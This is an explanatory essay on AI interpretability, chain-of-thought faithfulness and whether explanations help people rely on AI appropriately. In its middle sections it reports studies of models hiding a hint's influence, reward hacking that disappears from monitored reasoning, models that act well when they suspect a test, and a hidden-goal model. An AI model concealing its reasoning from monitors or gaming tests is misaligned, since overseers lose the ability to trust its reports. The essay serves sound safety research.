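Sparse autoencoders would be unnecessary if researchers could read the neurons directly. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they mostly can. Cammarata co-wrote the 2020 paper that presented a neuron that responds to both cats and cars as a textbook case of mixed meanings, but now thinks the field misread it. Cats and cars both have a V-shaped outline from certain angles, and the neuron also responds to other pointed shapes. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* lists foxes' faces and pool tables among these shapes, but not a dobermann's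 face or a snail's shell.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining oddities to neurons branching out as they learn. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then learned "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic, but each step makes sense.

The two theories make different predictions for a small network. If superposition is right, a network that runs out of neurons should start to pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata retrained an improved version of InceptionV1 at sizes that differed by a factor of 300, and reports that the smaller networks had broader concepts instead. For example, a smaller network had one neuron for all cars where a larger one had neurons for particular kinds. In the last layer, which had once seemed hopeless to interpret, 99 to 100 per cent of the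 neurons were easy to understand. This is good evidence against superposition in that image model.

For language models, the evidence is more preliminary. In many of them, a neuron's activation can be positive or negative, so Cammarata counts each sign, or "pole", separately. In the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. Cammarata notes that these figures depend on how many weak activations one includes and what counts as "one thing".

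Newspapers compared these results with a much lower figure from 2023, when Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7 per cent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. In a new random sample of 500 neurons from that model, Cammarata puts the share with one main meaning at about 70 per cent. Chance could shift that estimate by only about four points, but the two figures are hard to compare because the criterion has changed as well as the tools. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, makes the same objection to comparing 1.7 per cent with 90 per cent, though he calls the essay an important contribution.

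Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) provide firmer measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied a Qwen model that uses only some of its neurons for each token. Switching off the 92.2 per cent of those neurons with the weakest activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. AI agents then wrote a description of what each neuron does. Given only the description, another model could tell with 95 per cent accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron, although the comparison with random text made this fairly easy. In a harder test, the researchers disabled the neuron and replaced it with activations guessed from the description, which repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage. They also say that some neurons really are polysemantic.

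Research at Anthropic helps to explain why neurons could look so confusing before. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in the open model Llama 3.1 8B is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. The neuron's output makes the connection clear, because it promotes the word "John". Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. Individual facts were still spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

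### Readable parts and readable answers

A person could understand each neuron separately and still have no idea why a model gave a particular answer. Even the 7.8 per cent of neurons that Tigges and colleagues kept amounts to 320 in each layer for each token. In a model with 40 layers, that would be 12,800 neurons per token, or 6.4 million activations for an answer of 500 tokens.

The problem is worse in larger models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit, a 2.9 per cent rise in error, to 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the number needed rose about twentyfold, because the largest model has so many more neurons.

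Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, has a related objection. According to Hindustan Times, he worries that researchers may understand part of what a neuron does but will struggle to guarantee that they have missed nothing. In the article's example, a neuron for pointed objects could form part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. The example is far-fetched, but the concern is serious because the number of possible combinations grows far faster than the number of neurons. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* quotes Nanda as saying that Cammarata's work is "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He also thinks the essay defines too loosely what counts as a single meaning.

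Cammarata replies that understanding accumulates, as in a crossword, where each answer limits what the others can be. On this view, it may be easier to map a whole network than to look for one vague concept, such as deception, in a network that is mostly unmapped. If so, researchers who had mapped the neurons around "pointed objects" and "socks" would also know which later neurons combine the two. This is plausible, but nobody has yet mapped a whole large language model, and Cammarata calls the idea that such mapping might be most of what the field needs "highly speculative".

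Another Anthropic tool, the J-lens, translates directions inside a model into words they make the model more likely to produce. Anthropic's researchers say the J-lens accounts for less than a tenth of the activity inside Claude, and ask what the rest of the network is doing, in a passage that Pranav Viswanath quotes. Chris Olah, who leads Anthropic's interpretability research, has warned that a large part of neural networks may be "effectively unobservable dark matter", a remark quoted in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*.

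### Inspection before release

In April 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set the company a goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. Nanda argued the following month that interpretability would not reliably expose a deceptive model, and that developers should treat it as one safeguard among several.

Anthropic already uses these methods before it releases a model. Its *system card* for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the document that describes its tests of the model, gives an example from September 2025. In some safety tests the model wrote that it thought it was being tested, so it might have behaved well only for that reason. The researchers found internal representations connected with artificial or suspicious situations, suppressed them and ran the tests again. In some cases the model then misbehaved moderately more often, which showed that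 the ordinary scores had been somewhat too favourable. The experiment required access to the model's internals, and it could not show how the model would behave in every real situation.

Inspection can also help find a fault that nobody has described beforehand. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that had been given a hidden goal, to exploit the biases of the system that graded it. They expected the features for those biases to be active only where the biases were relevant, but the features were active in every conversation. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that researchers had retrained. They also found that most of the methods they tested for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. However, neurons were usually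 worse at recognising harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, much as sparse autoencoders had been at Google DeepMind.

This record fits Nanda's expectation better than Amodei's goal. The methods have found real problems, but mostly in models where researchers had planted a fault or already had a reason to look. To claim that inspection detects most problems, Anthropic would need to know how many it misses, and there is no list of the faults that nobody planted to check the results against.

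Tigges and colleagues had AI agents write the neuron descriptions because people could never describe millions of neurons by hand. Agents could in principle trace millions of answers too, which would remove the limit of one or two human hours per graph. But Barez and colleagues list false confidence from a partial or incorrect understanding as one of the field's risks, and a person who reads only an agent's summary would struggle to notice what it left out. Researchers can at least test a description of a single neuron by using it to predict the neuron's activations on new text, but they have no equally simple test for an agent's account of why a model gave a whole answer.

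## Can a language model explain itself?

If the bank let a language model decide on loans, a refused applicant could ask the model for its reasons and get an answer in fluent English within seconds. Such a *self-explanation* takes far less work than tracing neurons, and anyone can read it, but it is hard to find out whether it is true.

A language model writes one token at a time, and all the text so far is part of the input for the next token. The reasons it writes can therefore affect a decision such as "refused" only if it writes them first. Researchers call reasoning that comes before the answer a *chain of thought*. Developers train *reasoning models* to write long ones, often thousands of tokens.

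As with Lipton's game-playing program, training mostly rewards a language model's explanation for sounding like something a person would write, so an explanation written after the answer may not match what the model computed. For example, Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. They found that it combined a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit, but its explanation said that it had carried the one.

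A chain of thought may not match the computation either. The model runs through all of its layers to produce each token, and most of that computation does not appear in the text. The answer may already be fixed before the model writes the first word, in which case the written reasoning only justifies it.

### The hint test

Nobody knows everything that led a large model to an answer, so researchers cannot check a self-explanation against the full truth. But they can add one cause themselves and see whether the model mentions it. In the usual test, they:

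1. ask a multiple-choice question and note the answer, say C;
2. ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B";
3. keep only the cases in which the answer changes to B;
4. count how often the written reasoning in those cases mentions the hint.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, the prompt began with worked examples whose correct answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, and their explanations gave reasons based on the subject of the question without mentioning the pattern.

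In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Young (2026) repeated the test in *Lie to Me* with 12 models whose weights are public and found higher rates, from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. Model size was a poor predictor of the rate.

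Both studies tested DeepSeek-R1, and Young's figure of 74.8 per cent was almost twice Anthropic's. To explain the gap, Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the judge counted more as a mention, and that the model may have changed between the studies.

The choice of judge matters a great deal. Young mainly used another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method accepted any phrase that pointed to the hint, such as a reference to what the professor believed, and sent only unclear cases to a panel of three models.

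| Hint | Mentioned, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Mentioned, according to the phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists it as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained it by breaking into the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

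The professor hint ranks second from the bottom by one method and at the top by the other. A model can write "the professor says B" and then argue for B on other grounds, and people may reasonably disagree about whether that discloses the professor's influence. A disclosure rate therefore means little without the wording of the hint and the judge's instructions.

These rates apply to the chain of thought, which users often don't see. In a rougher keyword search, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young thinks the models suppress the information, though some final answers may be too short to include it.

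Asking a model to explain its output afterwards may not reveal what caused it. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers inserted a thought such as "I should avoid Lincoln" into a model's chain of thought, which reliably changed its output. When they asked the model to explain the output, it seldom mentioned the thought, and hardly ever did if the thought was extreme.

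All these experiments rely on artificial interference, but Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for false reasoning without it in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. They asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", and checked whether the models systematically answered yes to both, or no to both, with a plausible argument each time. They put the rate of such after-the-fact justification at 13 per cent for GPT-4o-mini, 2.17 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. These rates are encouraging, but the method catches only models that contradict themselves, so it would miss a model that always refused applicants from one postcode and always gave their debts as the reason.

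### Is an omission a falsehood?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test doesn't distinguish unfaithful reasoning from incomplete reasoning. A short text cannot list everything that influenced a computation spread over billions of weights, so omitting the hint doesn't prove that the stated reasons are false.

They tested three small models, and by the usual standard at least 80 per cent of the chains of thought were unfaithful. When they replaced those chains of thought with three dots, more than 20 per cent of the answers changed in many settings, so some of the reasoning had affected the answers even though it left out the hint. They also found that a hint can influence the answer through reasoning that never mentions it. For example, the professor's opinion might lead the model to stress the evidence for B, which might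 then lead it to answer B. The chain of thought would accurately report the second step but omit the first.

Their other main argument is weaker. They generated many chains of thought for each question and measured the chance that at least one of 16 would mention the hint. For one model and the professor hint, it was close to 90 per cent, which they take as a sign that the model had been omitting the hint for brevity. But if each chain of thought had only a 13 per cent chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be 89 per cent, and an applicant gets only one explanation. For hints in metadata or visual marks, extra attempts made little difference.

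The hint test shows that a real cause is missing from a chain of thought, though Zaman and Srivastava are right that it cannot show that the whole chain is false. For someone who suspects discrimination, the missing cause may be the only one that matters.

### When a model has to write its reasoning down

In 2025 Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguished two roles for a chain of thought. It may be a *rationalisation* of an answer the model has already reached, or part of the *computation*, because the problem is too hard to solve in one pass through the layers. In the second case the model has to write out its intermediate steps, so a reader may be able to see them.

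Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested this on 11 models from six families. A simple hint stated a wrong answer in a tag next to the question. A complex hint hid it in an arithmetic problem that the model had to solve first. They measured how often each model followed the hint without mentioning it, and subtracted how often it chose the same wrong answer with no hint.

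With simple hints, the result ranged from 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B to 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, it fell close to zero for most models and to 5 points for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 still often followed complex hints, but it almost always mentioned them.

This supports Emmons's argument, but Dhoot and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment cannot distinguish between two possible explanations. The models may have been unable to solve the arithmetic silently, or they may have been less willing to follow a hint once they had spelled it out.

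Models also differ in which tasks are too hard for them to do without writing out their working. Most of the 11 models needed to write it out to multiply large numbers, but doing so improved Opus 4.8's accuracy by at most 12 points. A safety test that relies on a model having to show its working therefore has to be repeated for each new model.

Dhoot and colleagues found that models usually wrote out their working even when they didn't need to. They suspect that training encourages this habit, and warn that different training could remove it. The habit therefore gives the bank only a weak guarantee that it will see the model's real reasons. A large model could probably compare an applicant's debts and income with a lending policy in one pass, without needing to write those reasons out.

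### Predicting the next answer

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, start from the premise that a good explanation should help people predict a model's answers in similar cases. If a model explains why it diagnosed a patient with heart disease, someone who reads the explanation should be better at predicting the model's diagnosis of a similar patient.

In their test, one model reads a patient's record, gives an answer and explains it. A second model, the predictor, sees the record and the answer, and guesses what the first model will say about another real patient whose record differs in one or two features. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

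score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 80 per cent of the time without the explanation and 86 per cent with it, the explanation raises accuracy by 6 of the 20 points needed to reach 100 per cent, so it scores 30 per cent.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics, using five predictors. Every model's explanations helped the predictors on average, with scores from 11 to 36.5 per cent. By subject, scores ranged from 6 per cent on moral dilemmas to 42.8 per cent on diabetes. Some of the shortfall was unavoidable, because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. A predictor that knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would have scored only 77.8 per cent, but the model's explanations scored less than half of that.

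About 6 to 15 per cent of explanations, depending on the model, were so misleading that all five predictors guessed wrong. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

The positive result is good evidence that self-explanations contain useful information, but weaker evidence that they report the causes of a model's answers. Mayne and colleagues also gave the predictors explanations by a different model that had reached the same answer but had no access to the first model's internals. These scored almost as well. In the GPT-5 family, a model's own explanations scored 35.9 per cent and the other model's 31.7, and in the other four families the gap was 3 points or less.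 The models' own explanations had a consistent advantage, so the models do seem to have some knowledge of themselves, but the other model's explanations provided around nine-tenths of the benefit.

An explanation can predict behaviour well and still give the wrong cause. Suppose the bank's language model bases its decisions on postcodes but writes that it refused the applicant because of her low income. If most people in that postcode earn little, a predictor that uses income will usually get the next decision right. The explanation would score well, but earning more would not help the applicant.

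An explanation can also be true without helping anyone predict what the model will do. "I chose B because the metadata listed it as the answer" doesn't show how the model would answer a similar question without metadata. This explanation would get no credit on the prediction test but full marks on the hint test. The prediction test is better for a doctor who wants to know how a model will assess her next patient. Someone who wants to know whether a particular factor influenced a decision needs an experiment that changes only that factor.

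Mayne and colleagues expect hint tests to lose their value because better models will stop falling for the hints. That hasn't happened yet. In the study by Dhoot and colleagues, GPT-5.5 followed simple hints without mentioning them more often than any other model, and it is newer than any GPT model Mayne and colleagues tested.

### How training changes the stated reasons

Dhoot and colleagues also examined four training stages of OLMo 3, whose developers publish its intermediate versions. After training to imitate example answers, the model followed hints most often but was also most likely to disclose it. It would often work out the right answer, write that the hint differed, and state that it was following the hint anyway. After the next stage, which trained it to produce answers that evaluators prefer, it followed hints less often. When it did, it tended to construct an argument for the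 hinted answer and present it as its own insight. These results cover only one family of models, but they show that training can make a model harder to mislead while also making it less likely to disclose a hint's influence.

Training can also unintentionally teach a model to leave things out. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally also applied to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut, or *reward hack*, is a way to get a good score without doing the task, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. The details are in a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The training run was small, and no production model came out of it.

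During the run, signs of hacking in the model's solutions became 26 per cent more common, while words connected with reward hacking became 61 per cent rarer in its reasoning. Anyone monitoring only those words would have wrongly thought that the problem was going away. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. The penalty on the reasoning probably caused this rise, because in a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the scoring, the model went on mentioning its hacks about as often as before. At the end of the first run, the model still mentioned almost two-thirds of its hacks.

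Google says it avoids training models directly against the systems that monitor their reasoning, according to a passage quoted by Mowshowitz in *Gemini 4 Argon*. This removes one incentive for a model to omit parts of its reasoning, but a model can fail to disclose a shortcut even without that incentive. Young reports that in Anthropic's 2025 study, models that learned to exploit hints during training mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time.

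The policy also doesn't stop models from needing fewer written steps. Mowshowitz notes that models are getting better at solving problems without writing their reasoning down. *astra is hard to monitor* quotes the system card for OpenAI's Astra model, which reports that in the company's own tests, Astra's written reasoning revealed less about misbehaviour than that of earlier models. If models keep improving at silent reasoning, future models may not need to write out their reasoning on problems that require today's models to do so.

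## Do explanations help people rely on AI when they should?

Even an accurate explanation of an AI's advice is of little use to a doctor or a loan officer unless it helps her tell good advice from bad. Researchers test whether explanations do this by giving groups of people the same advice, some with explanations and others without, and comparing their decisions.

### Why more trust is the wrong measure

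Suppose a loan officer decides 100 applications with advice from the bank's network, which is right about 80 of them. She can make two kinds of mistake: overruling right advice and following wrong advice. *Appropriate reliance* means following the network when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. The bank then adds explanations, and her decisions change:

| | Followed, no explanations | Overruled, no explanations | Followed, with explanations | Overruled, with explanations |
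|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice (80) | 60 | 20 | 66 | 14 |
| Wrong advice (20) | 8 | 12 | 14 | 6 |

She now follows the network 80 times instead of 68, and in a survey she would probably say that she trusts it more. But she still makes 72 correct decisions, because the network is right in six of the 12 extra cases where she follows it and wrong in the other six. She would have made 80 correct decisions by following it every time.

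Many studies of explanations measure trust or satisfaction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, calls an experiment with 118 people the most rigorous it found. Counterfactual explanations scored higher than LIME in that experiment on understanding, trust and satisfaction, but these measures don't show whether people caught more of the model's mistakes. People's opinions of explanations can also be poor predictors of their behavior. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not correlate with how closely they followed the AI.

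Improved accuracy can also be misleading evidence that explanations help. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) reviewed studies that credited explanations with making people more accurate. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1 per cent of the time alone and 74.6 per cent with an AI that gave explanations, but the AI alone was right 87.0 per cent of the time. When an AI is that much better than people, anything that makes them follow its advice more often will raise their accuracy.

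### Seeing inside a price model

One hope for readable models is that people who can see how a model works will notice when it goes wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Within each experiment, everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some people saw its weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, while for others it was a black box.

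People who saw the weights of the two-input model were the best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people with the eight-input black box followed theirs, even though both groups would have done better on ordinary apartments by copying their model.

The researchers also invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, which made its price far too high. People who could see the weights had the information to notice this, but they corrected the price less than people with a black box did. The difference appeared in three of the four experiments and was small to moderate, at roughly 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations based on the reported test statistics.

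Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that a screen full of numbers had distracted people from the odd layout. In the experiment where people who could see the weights did not do worse, everyone had estimated each price themselves before they saw the model. In the last experiment, some people saw a red message warning them that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. They corrected the price more, and those who could see the weights no longer did significantly worse than those who couldn't. So the harm probably came from how the researchers presented the model, and a simple change could prevent it.

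The participants were online workers paid a flat fee, and professional valuers might look more carefully. The researchers had time to search for faults, and they learned from the visible weights that an apartment with too many bathrooms would fool the model. But the weights hindered participants, who had to price one apartment after another.

### Reviews and law-school questions

Bansal and colleagues chose tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer questions from a law-school admission test. The AI got 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the law-school questions right.

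Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation was either the words LIME ranked as most influential or a phrase one of the researchers picked. For the law-school questions, it was a short argument based on a test-preparation book. People also earned a bonus for beating the AI, so they had a reason to look for its mistakes.

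On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time. When they saw the AI's answer and confidence, they were right 89 per cent of the time, better than either people or the AI alone. When they also saw LIME's explanations of the answer, they were right 88 per cent of the time. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either.

On beer reviews and law-school questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, much as with the loan officer. On book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by about 5 per cent when the AI was wrong, perhaps because people could easily spot most of its mistakes and became wary.

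Seven of the AI's eight mistakes on each set of 50 reviews were in the half where it was less confident, so its confidence was already a good guide to where its mistakes were likely to be. To add to this, an explanation would have had to help people catch the remaining mistake, or find the right answer once they suspected the AI was wrong.

### Clinicians and a biased model

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' breathing to fail. The clinicians saw some predictions from an ordinary model and some from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model rated pneumonia as very likely in anyone aged 80 or over.

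About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the parts of the chest X-ray that the model had used. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model's heatmap that highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. The patient did not have pneumonia, but some clinicians still diagnosed it.

Without any AI, the clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time. The predictions changed their accuracy by these percentage points:

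| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps reduced the harm from the biased models by 2.3 points (the table's figures are rounded), but this could easily be chance. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. Heatmaps might therefore do nothing or undo more than half of the damage, so a hospital couldn't count on them to protect its patients.

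Afroogh and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence against explanations but report only the 9.1-point drop. Without the 11.3-point drop for comparison, a reader could easily think the explanations caused the harm.

### What 106 experiments show on average

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured effects with Hedges' g, which gives the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference.

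It mattered much more who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding people made the results worse (g = −0.54). One of the experiments used the same set-up for several tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

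Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to overrule the AI. If so, explanations should most help people who already know enough to judge them.

They also suggest that researchers should pay less attention to explanations, which goes further than their evidence allows. The experiments they compared differed in many other ways, and they grouped every kind of explanation together, so an average near zero could include some explanations that help and others that do harm. Their evidence does show that adding just any explanation is not a general remedy.

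Medical experiments that isolate the effect of explanations have mostly found little benefit. The review of medical imaging describes one experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Working alone, they were right 82.5 per cent of the time. Their accuracy rose to 87.7 per cent when they saw the AI's prediction and to 88.5 per cent when they also saw a saliency map, but the second increase was not statistically significant.

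*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports an improvement that seems to have come from the AI's advice rather than its explanations. The 121 participants recognised about 60 per cent of infections with the AI, compared with 10 per cent when they used a standard clinical rule. Those who saw only figures on the AI's general performance did about as well as those who saw explanations.

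Language models can explain their answers in fluent prose. In a 2025 experiment with 308 people, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that such explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong.

### Why people follow wrong advice

People may take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent. Afroogh and colleagues quote an earlier study which concluded that people treat explanations as "a general signal of competence" instead of judging what each one says. They also cite research in which people trusted empty explanations about as much as genuine ones. In a study of brain and spine imaging, GPT-4's detailed, fluent reasons also made it seem competent, and encouraged people to defer to it even when its recommendation was wrong.

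Checking an explanation also takes effort. Bansal and colleagues' participants spent around 17 seconds on a review and around a minute on a law-school question. Only 2 per cent of the people who answered law-school questions said they used the explanations to check the AI's reasoning, probably because checking was almost as much work as answering the question. With reviews, some people used the highlighted words to read faster, which makes it easy to miss a reviewer's change of mind in the last sentence.

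If effort is the problem, explanations should help when they make checking easier. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in 2023 with mazes, where the AI named an exit and the explanation marked a route to it. In hard mazes, following the marked route was much quicker than solving the maze, and people accepted fewer wrong answers when they had the explanation. In easy mazes, which people could solve about as quickly as they could follow the route, the explanation made little difference.

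Many explanations don't help anyone check the AI's answer. As Afroogh and colleagues point out, a good saliency map of a mammogram highlights the lesion the radiologist has already found, but she still needs to decide whether to take a tissue sample. LIME can highlight the words that made a model call a review positive, but it will highlight some even if the review is negative.

By contrast, doctors could see from a readable model of pneumonia risk that it treated asthma as a sign of lower risk. They knew asthma is dangerous, so they could tell something was wrong. An explanation can help in this way only if it looks different when the model is wrong and its reader knows enough to notice.

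### Designs that helped

The apartment experiments suggest two simple measures, which are asking people for their own estimate first and warning them about unusual cases. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested stronger measures in 2021. Some people had to decide for themselves before they saw the AI's advice, while others had to wait for it or click to see it. These people followed wrong advice less often than people who received the advice with an explanation. But when the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a company that chose its design by customer satisfaction would probably choose badly.

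Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on a language model's wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Sources let people check an answer against something outside the model. Contradictions help only if people notice them, and training a model to sound more consistent might remove this warning sign without making its answers any better.

Bansal and colleagues designed an explanation that supported one answer when the AI was confident and the two most likely answers when it was not. As intended, people then agreed with the AI less often when it was unsure. But people can doubt the AI's answer without knowing the right one, and their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

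Other designs divide the work and give the AI only the parts it is clearly better at. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that had tried this with a division fixed in advance. The results were positive on average (g = 0.22), but with so few experiments this could be due to chance.

### Should verification replace explanation?

In a February 2026 position paper, Afroogh and colleagues conclude from such experiments that researchers should stop trying to explain black-box models to their users. They propose that experts in each field test AI systems, certify them and keep checking their predictions against actual outcomes. Users could then rely on the experts, as patients rely on doctors and pharmacists without understanding how a drug works.

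They argue against the obvious compromise of keeping the explanations and having experts check those too. They say that if an explanation misrepresents the model, an expert's approval only creates "expert-endorsed misinformation", and that if it represents the model accurately, the model was never a black box.

This reply doesn't account for explanations that are true but incomplete, such as the bank's statement that the applicant would have got the loan with lower debts. An expert can confirm that statement even though the rest of the network remains a black box.

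For their claims that most explanations are shallow and that interactive ones help users most, Afroogh and colleagues rely on Hoffman's review, *Evaluating machine-generated explanations* (2023). It scored each of the 34 systems on a scale of seven levels, according to how well its explanations support someone who is trying to work out how the AI behaves. Counting up its individual scores gives:

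| Level | What the user gets | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The features the AI used, for example in a heatmap | 9 |
| 2 | Examples it got right | 3 |
| 3 | Examples it got wrong | 2 |
| 4 | The rules by which it decides | 6 |
| 5 | The reasons for its mistakes | 0 |
| 6 | A way to explore what would change its output | 12 |
| 7 | A way to correct the AI and improve its explanations | 2 |

Fourteen of the 34 systems reached one of the top two levels, and the review remarks on how many reached level 6. Whether "most" systems are shallow depends on whether level 4, which covers the AI's decision rules, counts as shallow.

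More importantly, the review did not test any users. Three of its authors read the papers and agreed on the scores. They put interactive systems at the top because of existing research on how people learn, so the scores are not evidence that such systems help users most.

Defenders of explainable AI can answer that poor explanations don't discredit the aim. The clinicians' heatmaps and the words highlighted by LIME are level 1 explanations, and the review scored the apartment study at level 1 too. *Explanation User Interfaces* (2025), a review of how systems present explanations, says developers often treat presentation as secondary, which makes the systems less useful. *Explainable AI Reloaded* (2024) argues that a system needs more than a transparent algorithm to be explainable, because people also have to understand the setting in which it works.

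This is a fair answer, and the maze results show that a suitable explanation can reduce over-reliance. But better explanations don't always help. The arguments that Bansal and colleagues took from a test-preparation book were clear and well written, yet they didn't help people answer more questions correctly. Researchers who expect deeper explanations to do better should test them with both right and wrong advice and count how often people follow each.

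Expert verification can lead to the same over-reliance if it means asking an expert to approve each prediction. The clinicians in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues were qualified to check an AI's output, but biased models lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points even when no explanations were shown. The hospital would be more likely to discover the bias by testing the model on many patients with known diagnoses and comparing the results for those over and under 80.

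## Can trust in a black box be justified without an explanation?

A hospital can measure a model's accuracy by testing it on thousands of patients with known diagnoses, without learning how the model works. Doctors have long accepted this kind of evidence for drugs.

### The argument from medicine

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for more than fifty years and are still uncertain why it helps. In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London used such cases to argue against a general rule that medical AI must be explainable.

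London's main reason is that trial results are often more trustworthy than the theories that are supposed to explain them. Surgeons used to treat breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible because they believed this made the cancer less likely to return. Trials eventually showed the theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and retinol to people at high risk of lung cancer to try to prevent it, but stopped early because these people developed more lung cancer and died at a higher rate than the control group. A demand for explanations would not have protected the patients who had needless surgery, because their surgeons had an explanation.

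Insisting on readable models can also do harm if they are less accurate. Suppose 100 of the people a hospital screens have cancer, and a black box finds 95 of them while a readable model finds 90. The hospital would miss five more cancers by choosing the readable one.

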